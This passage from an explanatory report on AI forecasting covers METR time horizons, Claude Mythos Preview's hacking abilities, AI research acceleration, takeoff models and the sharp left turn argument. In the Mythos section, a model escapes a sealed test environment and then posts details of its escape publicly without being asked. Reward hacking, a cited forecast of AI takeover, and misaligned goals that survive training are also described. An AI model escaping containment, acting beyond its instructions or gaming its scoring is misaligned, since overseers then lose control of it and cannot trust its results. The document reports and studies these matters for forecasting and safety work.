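Forecasters have also overestimated progress. Greenblatt wrote in August 2025 that there had been reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by then. The best horizon was still under four hours, and it didn't pass eight until the following February. Greenblatt estimated that the horizon doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024, so progress had sped up, but less than those arguments suggested. Experts who knew METR's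 data well made both the underestimate and the overestimate, within about six months of each other.

### Too few long tasks

The latest points on the curve are uncertain, which makes it hard to forecast. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the length of the rest. Cotra counted 19 software tasks longer than eight hours and found that Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably. Few tasks were left that could distinguish it from a better model, so the confidence interval for its time horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours.

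With so few long tasks, the results depend heavily on the shape of the fitted curve. METR tested what would happen if Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The extra passes lowered its 50 percent horizon from 12 hours to 9. Failing a few very easy tasks makes the fitted curve shallower, so it declines more slowly as tasks get harder. Removing those failures makes the curve steeper, which shortens the 50 percent horizon but nearly doubles the 80 percent horizon, to over two hours. Other reasonable methods lower recent models' 50 percent horizons by up to 35 percent.

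The estimates of how long tasks take humans are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80 percent of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80 percent of expert estimates within a factor of four. The tasks listed as longest are therefore likely to be ones whose length METR has overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. Correcting for this might lower those horizons by about 30 percent, but METR cannot rule out anything from no reduction to 60 percent.

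Ignoring people who tried a task and failed creates an error in the other direction. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, finds that counting those attempts raises horizons by 28 to 47 percent. A systematic error in the human times could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, because multiplying all horizons by the same number moves the line up or down on a logarithmic plot without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. This could happen if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler had no data to check.

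The doubling time therefore depends less on the estimates of how long tasks take than on which tasks are used. METR's January revision shortened it from 165 to 131 days, mainly by changing the set of tasks.

An AI sometimes passes a task by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. METR searches for such cases with software and by hand, and several people review suspicious attempts before it finalizes the scores. When only a few long tasks distinguish the best models, a handful of these decisions can noticeably change the newest point on the curve.

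In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon estimates, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. When a model passes nearly every task, its few failures are not enough to show where its limit lies. Steady progress could then look like a jump in the estimated horizon, or the estimate could level off because METR had no harder tasks.

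Adding longer tasks may not fully solve this. Cotra points out that nobody can usefully divide a one-hour debugging job among several people, but teams routinely split a month-long project into smaller pieces. If most very long projects are collections of shorter ones, an AI that can do 80-hour tasks reliably might also make progress on projects of any length by dividing the work among many copies of itself. Its horizon in human working time would rise sharply after a modest improvement in skill. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because dividing up a project well is itself a long task. A colleague at METR has suggested instead measuring how long a large team of people would need.

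*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents new measurements that METR published in November 2026, which include much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising a report in *MIT Technology Review*, describes continued exponential growth in some capabilities but weaker results on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff judged none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

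### Test tasks and real work

The most common objection to the curve is that it exaggerates what AI can do in an ordinary job, and METR largely agrees. Its tasks come with full instructions, so the human completion times it uses are closer to those of a new employee than to those of someone who knows the project. The tasks also have clear right answers, and METR found that AI performs substantially worse when people judge its work as a whole than when automatic tests score it. METR expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

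In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six recent models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's capabilities index, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to measure the gap between METR's time horizons and those implied by data that OpenAI and Google published about their internal AI use. Naam estimated each model's METR horizon from its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At 80 percent success, these estimates were 33 times as long as the horizons implied by OpenAI's data for the same models, and 41 times as long as those implied by Google's.

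These ratios depend on estimated METR horizons, and 80 percent success is a demanding threshold for comparing them. In METR's formula, lowering $\beta$ from 0.6 to 0.4 cuts the 80 percent horizon to less than a third without changing the 50 percent horizon. Naam also considers the objection that some real tasks are impossible. If one in five were, no AI could reach 80 percent even on the shortest tasks. Even so, the choice of threshold is unlikely to explain all of a gap this large, and the gap fits what METR and Epoch AI found when people judged the work.

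For forecasting, the most important question is whether the gap is constant. If real-work horizons were always 33 times shorter but grew at the same rate, they would trail METR's curve by about five doublings, which is a little under two years at 131 days per doubling and under three at 196. METR's earlier measurements in other fields support a constant gap, since they showed similar exponential trends at different levels. Naam argues instead that the gap is widening, because the horizon in OpenAI's internal data grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's curve would predict. If that continues, METR's curve will be a poor guide to when AI can do most office work. But four months is hardly longer than the shortest doubling time METR has reported.

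## Claude Mythos Preview: one release ahead of the trend

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the model that soon outgrew METR's tasks. Because of the model's skill at hacking, Anthropic said it did not plan to put it on general sale. The announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports a "leap" in the model's ability to find flaws in software and turn them into working attacks. Over a few weeks, Anthropic had used the model to find thousands of serious flaws, nearly all without human guidance, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

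Anthropic expected similar abilities to spread soon, possibly to people who would use them for attacks. It therefore gave Mythos Preview to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, with up to $100 million of free use, so that they could fix flaws in their software first. No existing company rule required this. In the system card, the report on a new model's abilities and risks, Anthropic notes that the decision did not stem from its policy on catastrophic risk.

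### How Epoch AI measured the lead

Sceptics suspected Anthropic of exaggerating. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) compares the claim with all the public evidence Epoch's researchers could find. It treats finding flaws and exploiting them as separate skills, because a model could improve greatly at one and little at the other.

For exploitation, Epoch AI merged about fifteen benchmarks into a single index. The method places models' ability and tests' difficulty on one scale, so it can rank models that took different tests. Epoch AI then fitted a straight line to the index since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the line, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. This measure is nearly the same as AI Impacts' years of trend, except that Epoch AI counts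 from a fitted line and AI Impacts counts from the previous record.

Some people had concluded that GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview were equally good. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, for example, reports that finding from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Epoch AI gives two reasons for the confusion. Testers had compared GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to it but much weaker than the version Anthropic gave its partners in April. Both models were also near the maximum score on many of the tests.

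One input to the index looks doubtful. The figures for a test involving smart contracts (programs that hold and move digital money) come mostly from a set of 405 contracts, but Epoch AI seems to have taken Mythos Preview's perfect score from a later set of only 12. Epoch AI credits this test and three others with much of the improvement. A score from the larger set might shrink the lead a little, though the other three tests also show large gains.

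### Why the gain in finding flaws was unclear

No benchmark for finding flaws was still hard enough to separate the best models, so Epoch AI used public records instead. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 2.4 times the 2025 level in April and 3.6 times in May. This is weaker evidence of a jump than it looks, because the organisations had also just received a lot of free computing and started searching much harder. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget.

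Some evidence suggests that they would have. The startup AISLE reported that even small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited data-transfer tool, had already checked it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that it was better than the earlier tools.

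AISLE's test is weaker than it sounds, because recognising a flaw that someone has already located is easier than finding it among millions of lines of code. Curl may also have had few flaws left. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview is very good at finding flaws but that its predecessors were too, and that its clearest advantages are fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter. These could still make a large practical difference, because checking reports takes skilled people's time.

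### The same release on other measures

Whether the release was a jump also depends on how testers score exploitation. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a person about 20 hours. The table combines AISI's results for the early version with those in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, by Cheng, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic (2026).

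| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Average steps completed in the simulated attack, out of 32 | 16 | 22 |
| Complete attacks, out of 10 attempts | 0 | 3 |
| Known flaws exploited within two hours, out of 898 | 15 | 157 |
| Known browser flaws fully exploited, out of 41 | 0 | 21 |

The first two rows score the same attempts in different ways. The model improved solidly in the number of steps completed, and it was the first to finish the attack. The difference between the two results again comes from all-or-nothing scoring, which is the scoring that matters for an attack. In a later test, the stronger April version finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, so part of the jump came between two versions of one model.

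On broader measures the model was closer to the trend. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* calculates from METR's data that the length of software task AI can do with 80 percent reliability had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. Adding Mythos Preview shortens the doubling time only to 4.0 months. A model far ahead of the trend would have shortened it more, although METR's shortage of long tasks could be hiding some of the model's lead. In the smart-contract test, which measured how much simulated money each model could steal, Mythos Preview took $35 million, about 75 percent more than the next model. Cheng and colleagues still place it on the existing exponential trend, which had steepened since late 2025 to a doubling time of three weeks.

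In the system card, Anthropic also fitted two straight lines to an index of its models' general ability. The recent line was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as steep as the earlier one, depending on where the company put the break. That would be a kink in the trend, but the estimate for Mythos Preview has wide error bars, and Anthropic does not know whether the steeper growth will last.

In *Claude Mythos #3*, published in April, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz offered a way to reconcile these results. Mowshowitz thinks the model is not a break in the trend once one allows for its larger size and the time that had passed, but that being able to make models larger again was itself a break. If so, capability could have risen smoothly with inputs but jumped in calendar time. Mowshowitz also says the model had crossed a threshold beyond which its hacking skills became frightening. This claim about consequences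 could be true whether or not the model was ahead of schedule.

### Seven months beside the historical jumps

AI Impacts calls a jump substantial if it is at least ten years ahead of the trend. Claude Mythos Preview was an estimated seven months ahead, and even the top of Epoch AI's interval is about a ninth of that threshold. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, by comparison, was about two thousand years ahead. The best-known recent leap in AI was therefore not a discontinuity by the usual standard. Even so, a software company that expected to face AI systems of this kind in November 2026 would have faced them in April.

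The comparison is also a poor measure of how much changed, because the same change amounts to a shorter lead when the trend is steeper. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Seven months at that rate is about one and a half doublings, which makes the tasks 2.8 times as long. The same increase would be a twelve-month lead if the doubling time were eight months, as AISI had estimated just three months earlier.

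### Who saw it coming

Anthropic had given some warning. In March, about a month before it announced Mythos Preview, it said that Opus 4.6 was excellent at finding flaws in the Firefox browser but had exploited them only twice in several hundred attempts (InfoQ, 2026). It correctly added that this gap was unlikely to "last very long". But Anthropic had been using an early version of Mythos Preview internally since 24 February, so whoever wrote the statement may already have seen the gap close. The statement also didn't say when the gap would close or how large the change would be, which defenders would have needed to know to plan.

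Outsiders had only the public trend to go on. AISI first estimated a doubling time of eight months, then 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded the trends implied by both estimates. AISI warns that its curve is not a prediction, and it could not tell whether the two models were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. It had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview passed all six on every attempt.

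Anthropic detected the ability by testing the model once it existed, though not with its standard benchmarks, nearly all of which had become too easy. Cheng and colleagues write that no public test of exploitation was hard enough, so the company had the model search real software for unknown flaws and try to exploit them. Two harder tests appeared in the following weeks. One of them, the source of the 41 browser flaws in the table, scores models on 16 stages leading to a full exploit. Of the models tested on it, only those since Opus 4.6 got past the early stages, and only Mythos Preview regularly went much further.

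A tester who had that ladder in February would have seen Opus 4.6 partway up and had reason to expect more from the next model. But researchers built the ladder only after the skill had appeared, as with the warning signs inside small networks. A model's place on the ladder also doesn't show how soon the next model will reach the top.

### How much time the restriction bought

On 9 June, nine weeks after the April announcement, Anthropic put a comparable model on general sale as Claude Fable 5. Some partners had started using Mythos Preview a few weeks before the announcement. Access to the model's hacking skills remained restricted after June. Fable 5 had safeguards that blocked hacking tasks, and Anthropic gave the same model with fewer restrictions, named Mythos 5, only to selected users.

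Defenders used the head start. Ars Technica's *Mozilla* (2026) reports that by 21 April Mozilla had used the model to find 271 security flaws in a single version of Firefox. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said it did the equivalent of a year of testing in under three weeks with several leading models. Both companies were working with Anthropic and had free use of the model, which is a reason to treat their enthusiasm with some caution.

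In June the government interrupted the schedule with what paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, calls an export ban, which made both new models unavailable. More than 100 American institutions got Mythos back around the end of the month, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, but the public had to wait until July for Fable. The ban kept the models from possible attackers, but it also took them away from defenders in the middle of their work.

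Staged release also has drawbacks for ordinary customers. Anthropic's own table for version 5.1, released in September, showed that the safeguards lowered the public model's score on a general computing test by 5.1 points, on tasks that paddo says had nothing to do with hacking. By then Anthropic had begun to loosen the safeguards. According to its *System Card* (2026) for that version, the public model could look for flaws in source code, while riskier uses stayed blocked. In October the company expanded its scheme for giving approved security professionals fuller access.

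A company can stage only its own releases, so the time it gains depends on how far behind its competitors are. If the rest of the field had followed Epoch AI's trend line, it would have reached Mythos Preview's April level around early November, with a range from July 2026 to May 2027. This is broadly consistent with Cheng and colleagues, who wrote in late May that they expected models this capable to become widely available in six to twelve months. OpenAI also held back a version of GPT-5.5 built for security work, offering it only to security professionals, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*, but the next developer is not obliged to do the same.

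### Would the tests catch the next one?

In November 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and judged that it had not crossed the company's threshold for helping experts create new biological weapons. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with the decision but expects that, after a series of moderate improvements, some model will one day bring a step change, and is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance". In the biology tests, graders estimated that experts without the model would need 15 working days to reproduce its users' work, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. Mowshowitz asks what higher number would have triggered the threshold. Without that number, a rising score cannot show how close the threshold is, the way Fermi's readings could.

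Anthropic partly concedes the point in its August 2026 *Risk Report*, which lists among the limitations of its argument about misaligned models that their abilities "might change suddenly with scale". The experience with Mythos Preview partly answers Mowshowitz, since the company noticed the new ability in time to restrict the release, even though its usual tests had stopped being informative. But hacking is unusually easy to check because an exploit either works or doesn't, and nobody can safely run the equivalent test for a weapon.

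Noticing a jump in capability before release may be too late to prevent harm by the model itself while the company uses it internally. Restricting sales only protects the public from the model's customers. By the April announcement, staff had been using early versions for six weeks. In one test during that period, researchers asked the model to break out of a sealed computer and send them a message. It did so, then posted details of its escape on several obscure public websites without being asked.

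## AI that speeds up AI research: continuous growth that leaves little time

AI companies use their newest models, often before the public has heard of them, to help build the next ones. Better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. If this feedback is strong enough, capability could grow continuously and still become dangerous before governments, or even the companies, had time to respond.

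Researchers call the strong form of this feedback an intelligence explosion. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI writes better software (the algorithms and data that turn computing power into capability), designs better chips, or helps to manufacture more of them. A loop that runs only through software needs no new factories, so it could be the fastest, and it could happen entirely inside a company's existing data centres.

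### The growth equation

A simple equation describes the feedback:

$$\frac{dC}{dt} = k\,C^{p}.$$

Here $k$ is a constant that sets the overall pace (unrelated to the reactor's multiplication factor), and $p$ measures how strongly present capability speeds up further progress. Dividing both sides by $C$ gives the growth rate, $k\,C^{p-1}$. If $p$ is below 1, the growth rate falls as capability rises, so each doubling takes longer than the last. If $p$ is exactly 1, the growth rate is constant and growth is exponential, with a doubling time of $\ln 2/k$. If $p$ is above 1, growth is hyperbolic, meaning the growth rate rises with capability and each doubling takes less time than the last.

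In general, each doubling takes $2^{1-p}$ times as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.3 months, the equation gives:

| $p$ | First four doublings, in months | When the equation reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.3, 6.1, 8.6, 12.2 | Never |
| 1 | 4.3, 4.3, 4.3, 4.3 | Never |
| 1.32 | 4.3, 3.4, 2.8, 2.2 | After about 22 months |
| 2 | 4.3, 2.2, 1.1, 0.5 | After about 9 months |

None of these curves contains a jump. The slope is finite as long as $C$ is finite, so capability passes through every intermediate level. Someone who measured capability only once a year could still mistake the steep part of the last two curves for a jump.

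Hyperbolic growth would reach infinity in a finite time, which real growth cannot do. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind study of what might follow human-level AI, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) call sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption. Frictions usually slow such growth long before it nears infinity and bend it into an S-shape. Genewein and colleagues add that nobody knows where those frictions would begin for AI research.

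The value of $p$ depends on a contest between two effects. Suppose that the research effort a company can apply grows as $C^a$, because AI does more of the work, and that the effort needed for each further percentage gain grows as $C^b$, because researchers use up the easy discoveries. The growth rate is then proportional to $C^{a-b}$, so

$$p = 1 + a - b.$$

Growth accelerates if AI adds to research effort faster than the remaining problems get harder. Fermi's pile had no equivalent of $b$, so its intensity doubled at a constant rate after the threshold. For AI research, neither $a$ nor $b$ is well known, and both could change as AI takes over more of the work.

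### The response window

The value of $p$ also depends on the scale used for $C$. For people who need to prepare, the time between a warning they could act on and the arrival of a dangerous capability is more useful than $p$, and it does not depend on the scale.

If capability doubles every $d$ months, then going from a warning level $W$ to a danger level $D$ takes $\log_2(D/W)$ doublings. The response window is therefore

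$$T = d\,\log_2\frac{D}{W}.$$

Suppose, for illustration, that people take the warning seriously when AI can complete tasks that take a human expert 40 hours, about a working week, and that AI becomes dangerous when it can complete tasks that take 2,000 hours, about a working year. Nobody has shown that danger begins at 2,000 hours, or at any particular task length. Going from 40 hours to 2,000 is a 50-fold increase, or about 5.6 doublings.

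The doubling times in the table are close to METR's first estimate and its later estimate for models released since 2023. In the accelerating case, the first doubling takes 4.3 months and each later one takes 20 percent less time than the one before, which corresponds to $p = 1.32$.

| Path from 40 to 2,000 hours | Response window | Time left once AI reaches 500 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 7 months | 40 months | 14 months |
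| Doubling every 4.3 months | 24 months | 8.6 months |
| Doublings that start at 4.3 months and keep getting 20 percent shorter | 15 months | 3.4 months |
| A jump in one day, foreseen 24 months ahead | 24 months | None, because no AI is ever at 500 hours |

If $q$ is the ratio of each doubling time to the one before and $n$ is the number of doublings, the accelerating case follows from

$$T = d\,\frac{1-q^{\,n}}{1-q}.$$

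The foreseen jump gives people nine months more than smooth, accelerating growth does. Foreseeing a jump so precisely would take a theory like Fermi's, which AI lacks. The comparison still shows that smooth growth can leave a short window and that a jump does not guarantee one. But developers facing the jump would have no intermediate systems to practise on during their 24 months of preparation, while those on the smooth paths could test their methods on systems at 80, 160 and 320 hours.

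Acceleration is also hard to detect early enough to act on. When AI reaches 160 hours, the accelerating path is less than a month ahead of the steady 4.3-month path, which is well within the uncertainty of any one measurement. At 500 hours it is almost four months ahead, which someone might well notice, but the danger level is then only 3.4 months away.

If growth is accelerating, people gain much more time by acting on an earlier warning than by finding out that the danger lies further off. On the steady path, with a doubling every 4.3 months, raising the danger level from 2,000 hours to 8,000 adds 8.6 months, and so does lowering the warning level from 40 hours to 10. On the accelerating path, the higher danger level adds only about two months, while the lower warning level adds 12, because the early doublings are the slow ones.

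The formula assumes that people start to respond the moment AI reaches the warning level. In practice, the window shrinks by however long they take to measure the capability and agree on what it means. Four months of debate would use up a tenth of the 40-month window and more than a quarter of the 15-month one.

### Labour, compute and experiments

How fast capability accelerates depends on how much of AI progress comes from research that AI can speed up. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year chips give 1.5 times as much computing power per dollar, spending on them grows 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result to a third. Multiplying these gives growth in "effective compute" of about tenfold a year. They warn that each factor is uncertain and the true rate may be higher.

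On these figures, algorithms supply a little under half of the growth. If AI speeds up only the algorithms, doubling the overall pace would require algorithmic progress about 3.2 times as fast as before. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, similarly estimates 2.5 to 3 times and uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour $L$ and compute for experiments $E$ matter about equally, so research effort is proportional to $\sqrt{L \times E}$. With $E$ fixed, speeding up research by a factor of 2 to 3 takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Faster research uses up easy discoveries sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes even more labour. Cotra roughly guesses that AI would now have to make researchers about ten times as productive to double overall progress. Anthropic's staff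 informally report a factor of about 12, but people are not very good at judging how much a tool speeds them up.

The square root implies that labour can substitute for compute at every scale, an assumption that favours a strong feedback loop. If each experiment needs a fixed amount of compute, extra ideas will have to wait for it. Work that AI doesn't speed up similarly limits a researcher's output. Suppose coding takes half of a researcher's time, every project needs the same mix of coding and other work, and AI makes coding 23 times as fast. The researcher then finishes projects only about 1.9 times as fast.

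In a July note, METR (2026) weighs two explanations for an eightfold rise in the amount of code Anthropic's researchers produce. One is that AI speeds up coding by a factor of at least 23, but extra code is worth little because other work holds researchers back. The other is that the speedup is smaller and extra code is very valuable. Both explanations fit the rise, so the amount of code is a poor measure of how much faster research is going.

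Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into three stages: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. Compute limits the middle stage. Davidson thinks recent progress rules out economists' strongest claims about bottlenecks, because extra labour has already roughly doubled the pace. Compute could still become the limit later, which Davidson always considered the most plausible version of the bottleneck argument. Some algorithms may also work only in very large models, so no number of AI researchers could discover them without larger training runs.

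Companies must also train a new model before they can benefit from better algorithms. When the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, added this delay to its forecasting model in August 2026, its estimated probability of very fast takeoffs fell.

### Models of takeoff speed

Christiano defines a slow takeoff by economic growth instead of research. The full version, which AI Impacts quotes, requires world output to double in four years before it first doubles in one, and to double in eight years before it doubles in two.

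Smooth hyperbolic growth usually counts as slow under this definition. If world output followed the growth equation with $p = 2$, it could double in four years, then in two, then in one. The equation would reach infinity a year later, so the model would break down eight years after the first doubling began. A takeoff that counts as slow by Christiano's test can therefore leave governments less than eight years to respond.

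Economic output can also be a misleading measure of the technology. The forum post *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* divides the economy into an AI-driven part and the rest, and points out that the AI part may have little effect on total output until just before it dominates. For example, suppose the AI part is 1 percent of output and quadruples every year, while the rest grows by 3 percent a year. Although the AI part's growth rate never changes, total output begins its first one-year doubling after less than three years, about four months before it completes any four-year doubling. Under a strict reading of the definition, this is a fast takeoff. An AI could also become dangerous before it had any visible effect on output.

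Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy avoids the problem by measuring what AI could do. It defines takeoff as the time from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. Davidson estimated how much more effective compute full automation would need, then modelled how quickly companies would get it as spending rose and AI took over research. The median estimate for takeoff was about three years, but it depends heavily on the size of the compute gap. If automating every task took 10,000 times as much effective compute as automating 20 percent, growth of tenfold a year would close the gap in four years, and any help from AI would shorten that.

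*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* comes from Forethought, a research organisation that Davidson later joined. In 2025 Davidson and a Forethought colleague estimated what would happen once AI fully automated AI research, even if the supply of chips stopped growing. They gave about a 60 percent chance that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that they would compress more than ten years into less than one. At a doubling time of 4.3 months, three years of progress is more than eight doublings. If those were spread evenly over a year, the increase from 40 to 2,000 hours would take about eight months. Davidson calls the estimates of how far software could improve especially speculative, since they came partly from interviews, and accepts that a wider range would make really dramatic explosions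 more likely.

The best-known forecast is *AI 2027* (2025), a dated scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues in which AI companies automate coding, then research, and AI speeds up progress more at each stage. *Introducing AI 2027* summarises the scenario, in which AI passes human level in mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028. In the supporting forecast, AI research runs five times as fast once AI codes better than the best engineers, and 25 times as fast once it matches the best researchers. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note saying that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their median dates were somewhat later.

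Their forecasts have since moved in both directions. By the start of 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" was late 2029. This is when a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for the work. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the median to mid-2028. In August, the group judged that events were moving at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's speed. Three months later, it concluded that the acceleration from AI was five months ahead of the scenario.

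### The acceleration at Anthropic

The November change followed an investigation in which METR staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, interviewing researchers and examining internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3, and it guesses that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent.

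The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across other reasonable ways of analysing the data. When METR included other developers' models, the factor fell to 1.4. This may be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do.

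*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the public models alone fit a one-time jump in capability at Mythos Preview, with no change in the rate of progress afterwards. The unreleased models rule out that account because they kept improving faster than models did before Mythos Preview. People outside the company could therefore have mistaken the acceleration for a one-off gain.

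They also cannot check most of the argument. Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers. METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. METR reports no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks too.

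Forecasters with a detailed model did not expect an acceleration this large. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converts METR's figures into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI alone. In August, the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4 percent chance of an acceleration that large by November. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

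Lifland and colleagues now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. By this they mean, roughly, AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the member of the group who expected it soonest, had given a 50 percent chance that it would arrive before 2029. Their new estimates come from several methods:

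| Method | Expected date |
|---|---|
| Their full model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how many research tasks AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending staff reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the methods depend on data from one company over about a year. Lifland and colleagues also say they reached no strong conclusion about why their earlier model was wrong. Even so, if METR's assessment counts as the warning and this kind of AI as the danger, the time to respond is between about three months and about a year and a half.

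Cotra, who did not take part in METR's investigation, thinks a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That requires the acceleration to compound, a stronger claim than that progress has doubled in speed. A single doubling of the growth rate is a kink, after which growth could continue steadily at the new rate. For $p$ to be above 1, the growth rate must keep rising as capability does.

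There is some evidence that it has been rising. Lifland and colleagues test their model against an AI-driven acceleration of 1.2 in May and 1.7 in November, though both figures are rough. Cotra's argument about easy discoveries also supports this, because holding a doubled pace requires AI to keep adding more labour. Davidson is more cautious, and now considers it much more likely that AI will automate research soon but only moderately more likely that an explosion will follow. On Davidson's account, AI now supplies much more research labour than expected, which raises $a$ in the equation above. But part of the recent speedup came from a period when progress was easier because companies were expanding reinforcement learning (training by reward), and those gains could run out.

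### Why a "slow" takeoff can arrive sooner

The same task lengths illustrate Raemon's argument that a smooth takeoff can take less calendar time than an abrupt one, because AI speeds up research throughout. Suppose AI can do 40-hour tasks, and the length of task it can do doubles every seven months. If AI doesn't speed up AI research until it can do 2,000-hour tasks, it reaches that point in 40 months, and an abrupt takeoff might then follow. If it helps throughout, so that each doubling takes 20 percent less time than the last, the takeoff is smoother but AI reaches 2,000 hours in only 25 months.

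Christiano's own forecasts show that someone can expect AI progress to be gradual and still expect it soon. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that in November 2026 Christiano said AI was on course for very rapid progress very soon, with a possible takeover by AI within 6 to 12 months. Christiano also called for a pause until alignment and security were in much better shape. Mowshowitz notes that many people remain sceptical of such short forecasts.

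One safety advantage of early acceleration is that the systems that speed up capabilities research can also help people find flaws, run experiments and test new models before the most dangerous systems exist. If safety research sped up exactly in step with capability, people would do the same amount of it in every doubling, and the 15-month window in the worked example would contain as much safety work as 24 months at the initial pace. On an abrupt path, AI might offer little such help until it was already dangerous.

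Safety work probably won't speed up that much. If half of it has to go at a fixed human pace, only about 18 months' worth gets done in the 15 months. That half includes long-running tests, legislation and agreements between governments. METR's estimate of a doubled pace concerns well-specified tasks, whereas much safety work lacks a clear test of success. Safety researchers also compete with capabilities researchers for compute, and a company in a race may not give them more of it. An AI's help is also worth less when the question is whether that AI is trustworthy.

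## The sharp left turn argument: which property each premise needs

Rapid progress leaves less time for safety work, but it doesn't explain why methods that work on today's AI systems would fail on later ones. Nate Soares of MIRI offered an explanation in his June 2022 essay *A central AI alignment problem*. It describes a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities generalize widely but its alignment does not. Parts of the argument depend heavily on how fast capability grows, but very little of it depends on a jump in capability.

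### Why capability would generalize and alignment would not

Soares imagines a team whose AI becomes good enough at physics, bioengineering and psychology to threaten the world more or less on its own. The team would not need to train it for its most dangerous feats, just as people reached the moon although natural selection had never favoured good rocket engineers.

Soares expects this breadth because many different training tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, and those lessons have a simple logical structure. He calls this an attractor well. An AI trained far enough will end up thinking accurately wherever it started, as a ball in a bowl settles near the bottom. But accurate thinking serves almost any goal, so no comparable well draws the AI towards the goal its developers had in mind. Yudkowsky makes the same point in terms of feedback. Training corrects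 false beliefs because they lead to wrong predictions, but an AI with the wrong goal can still do well on every test in training.

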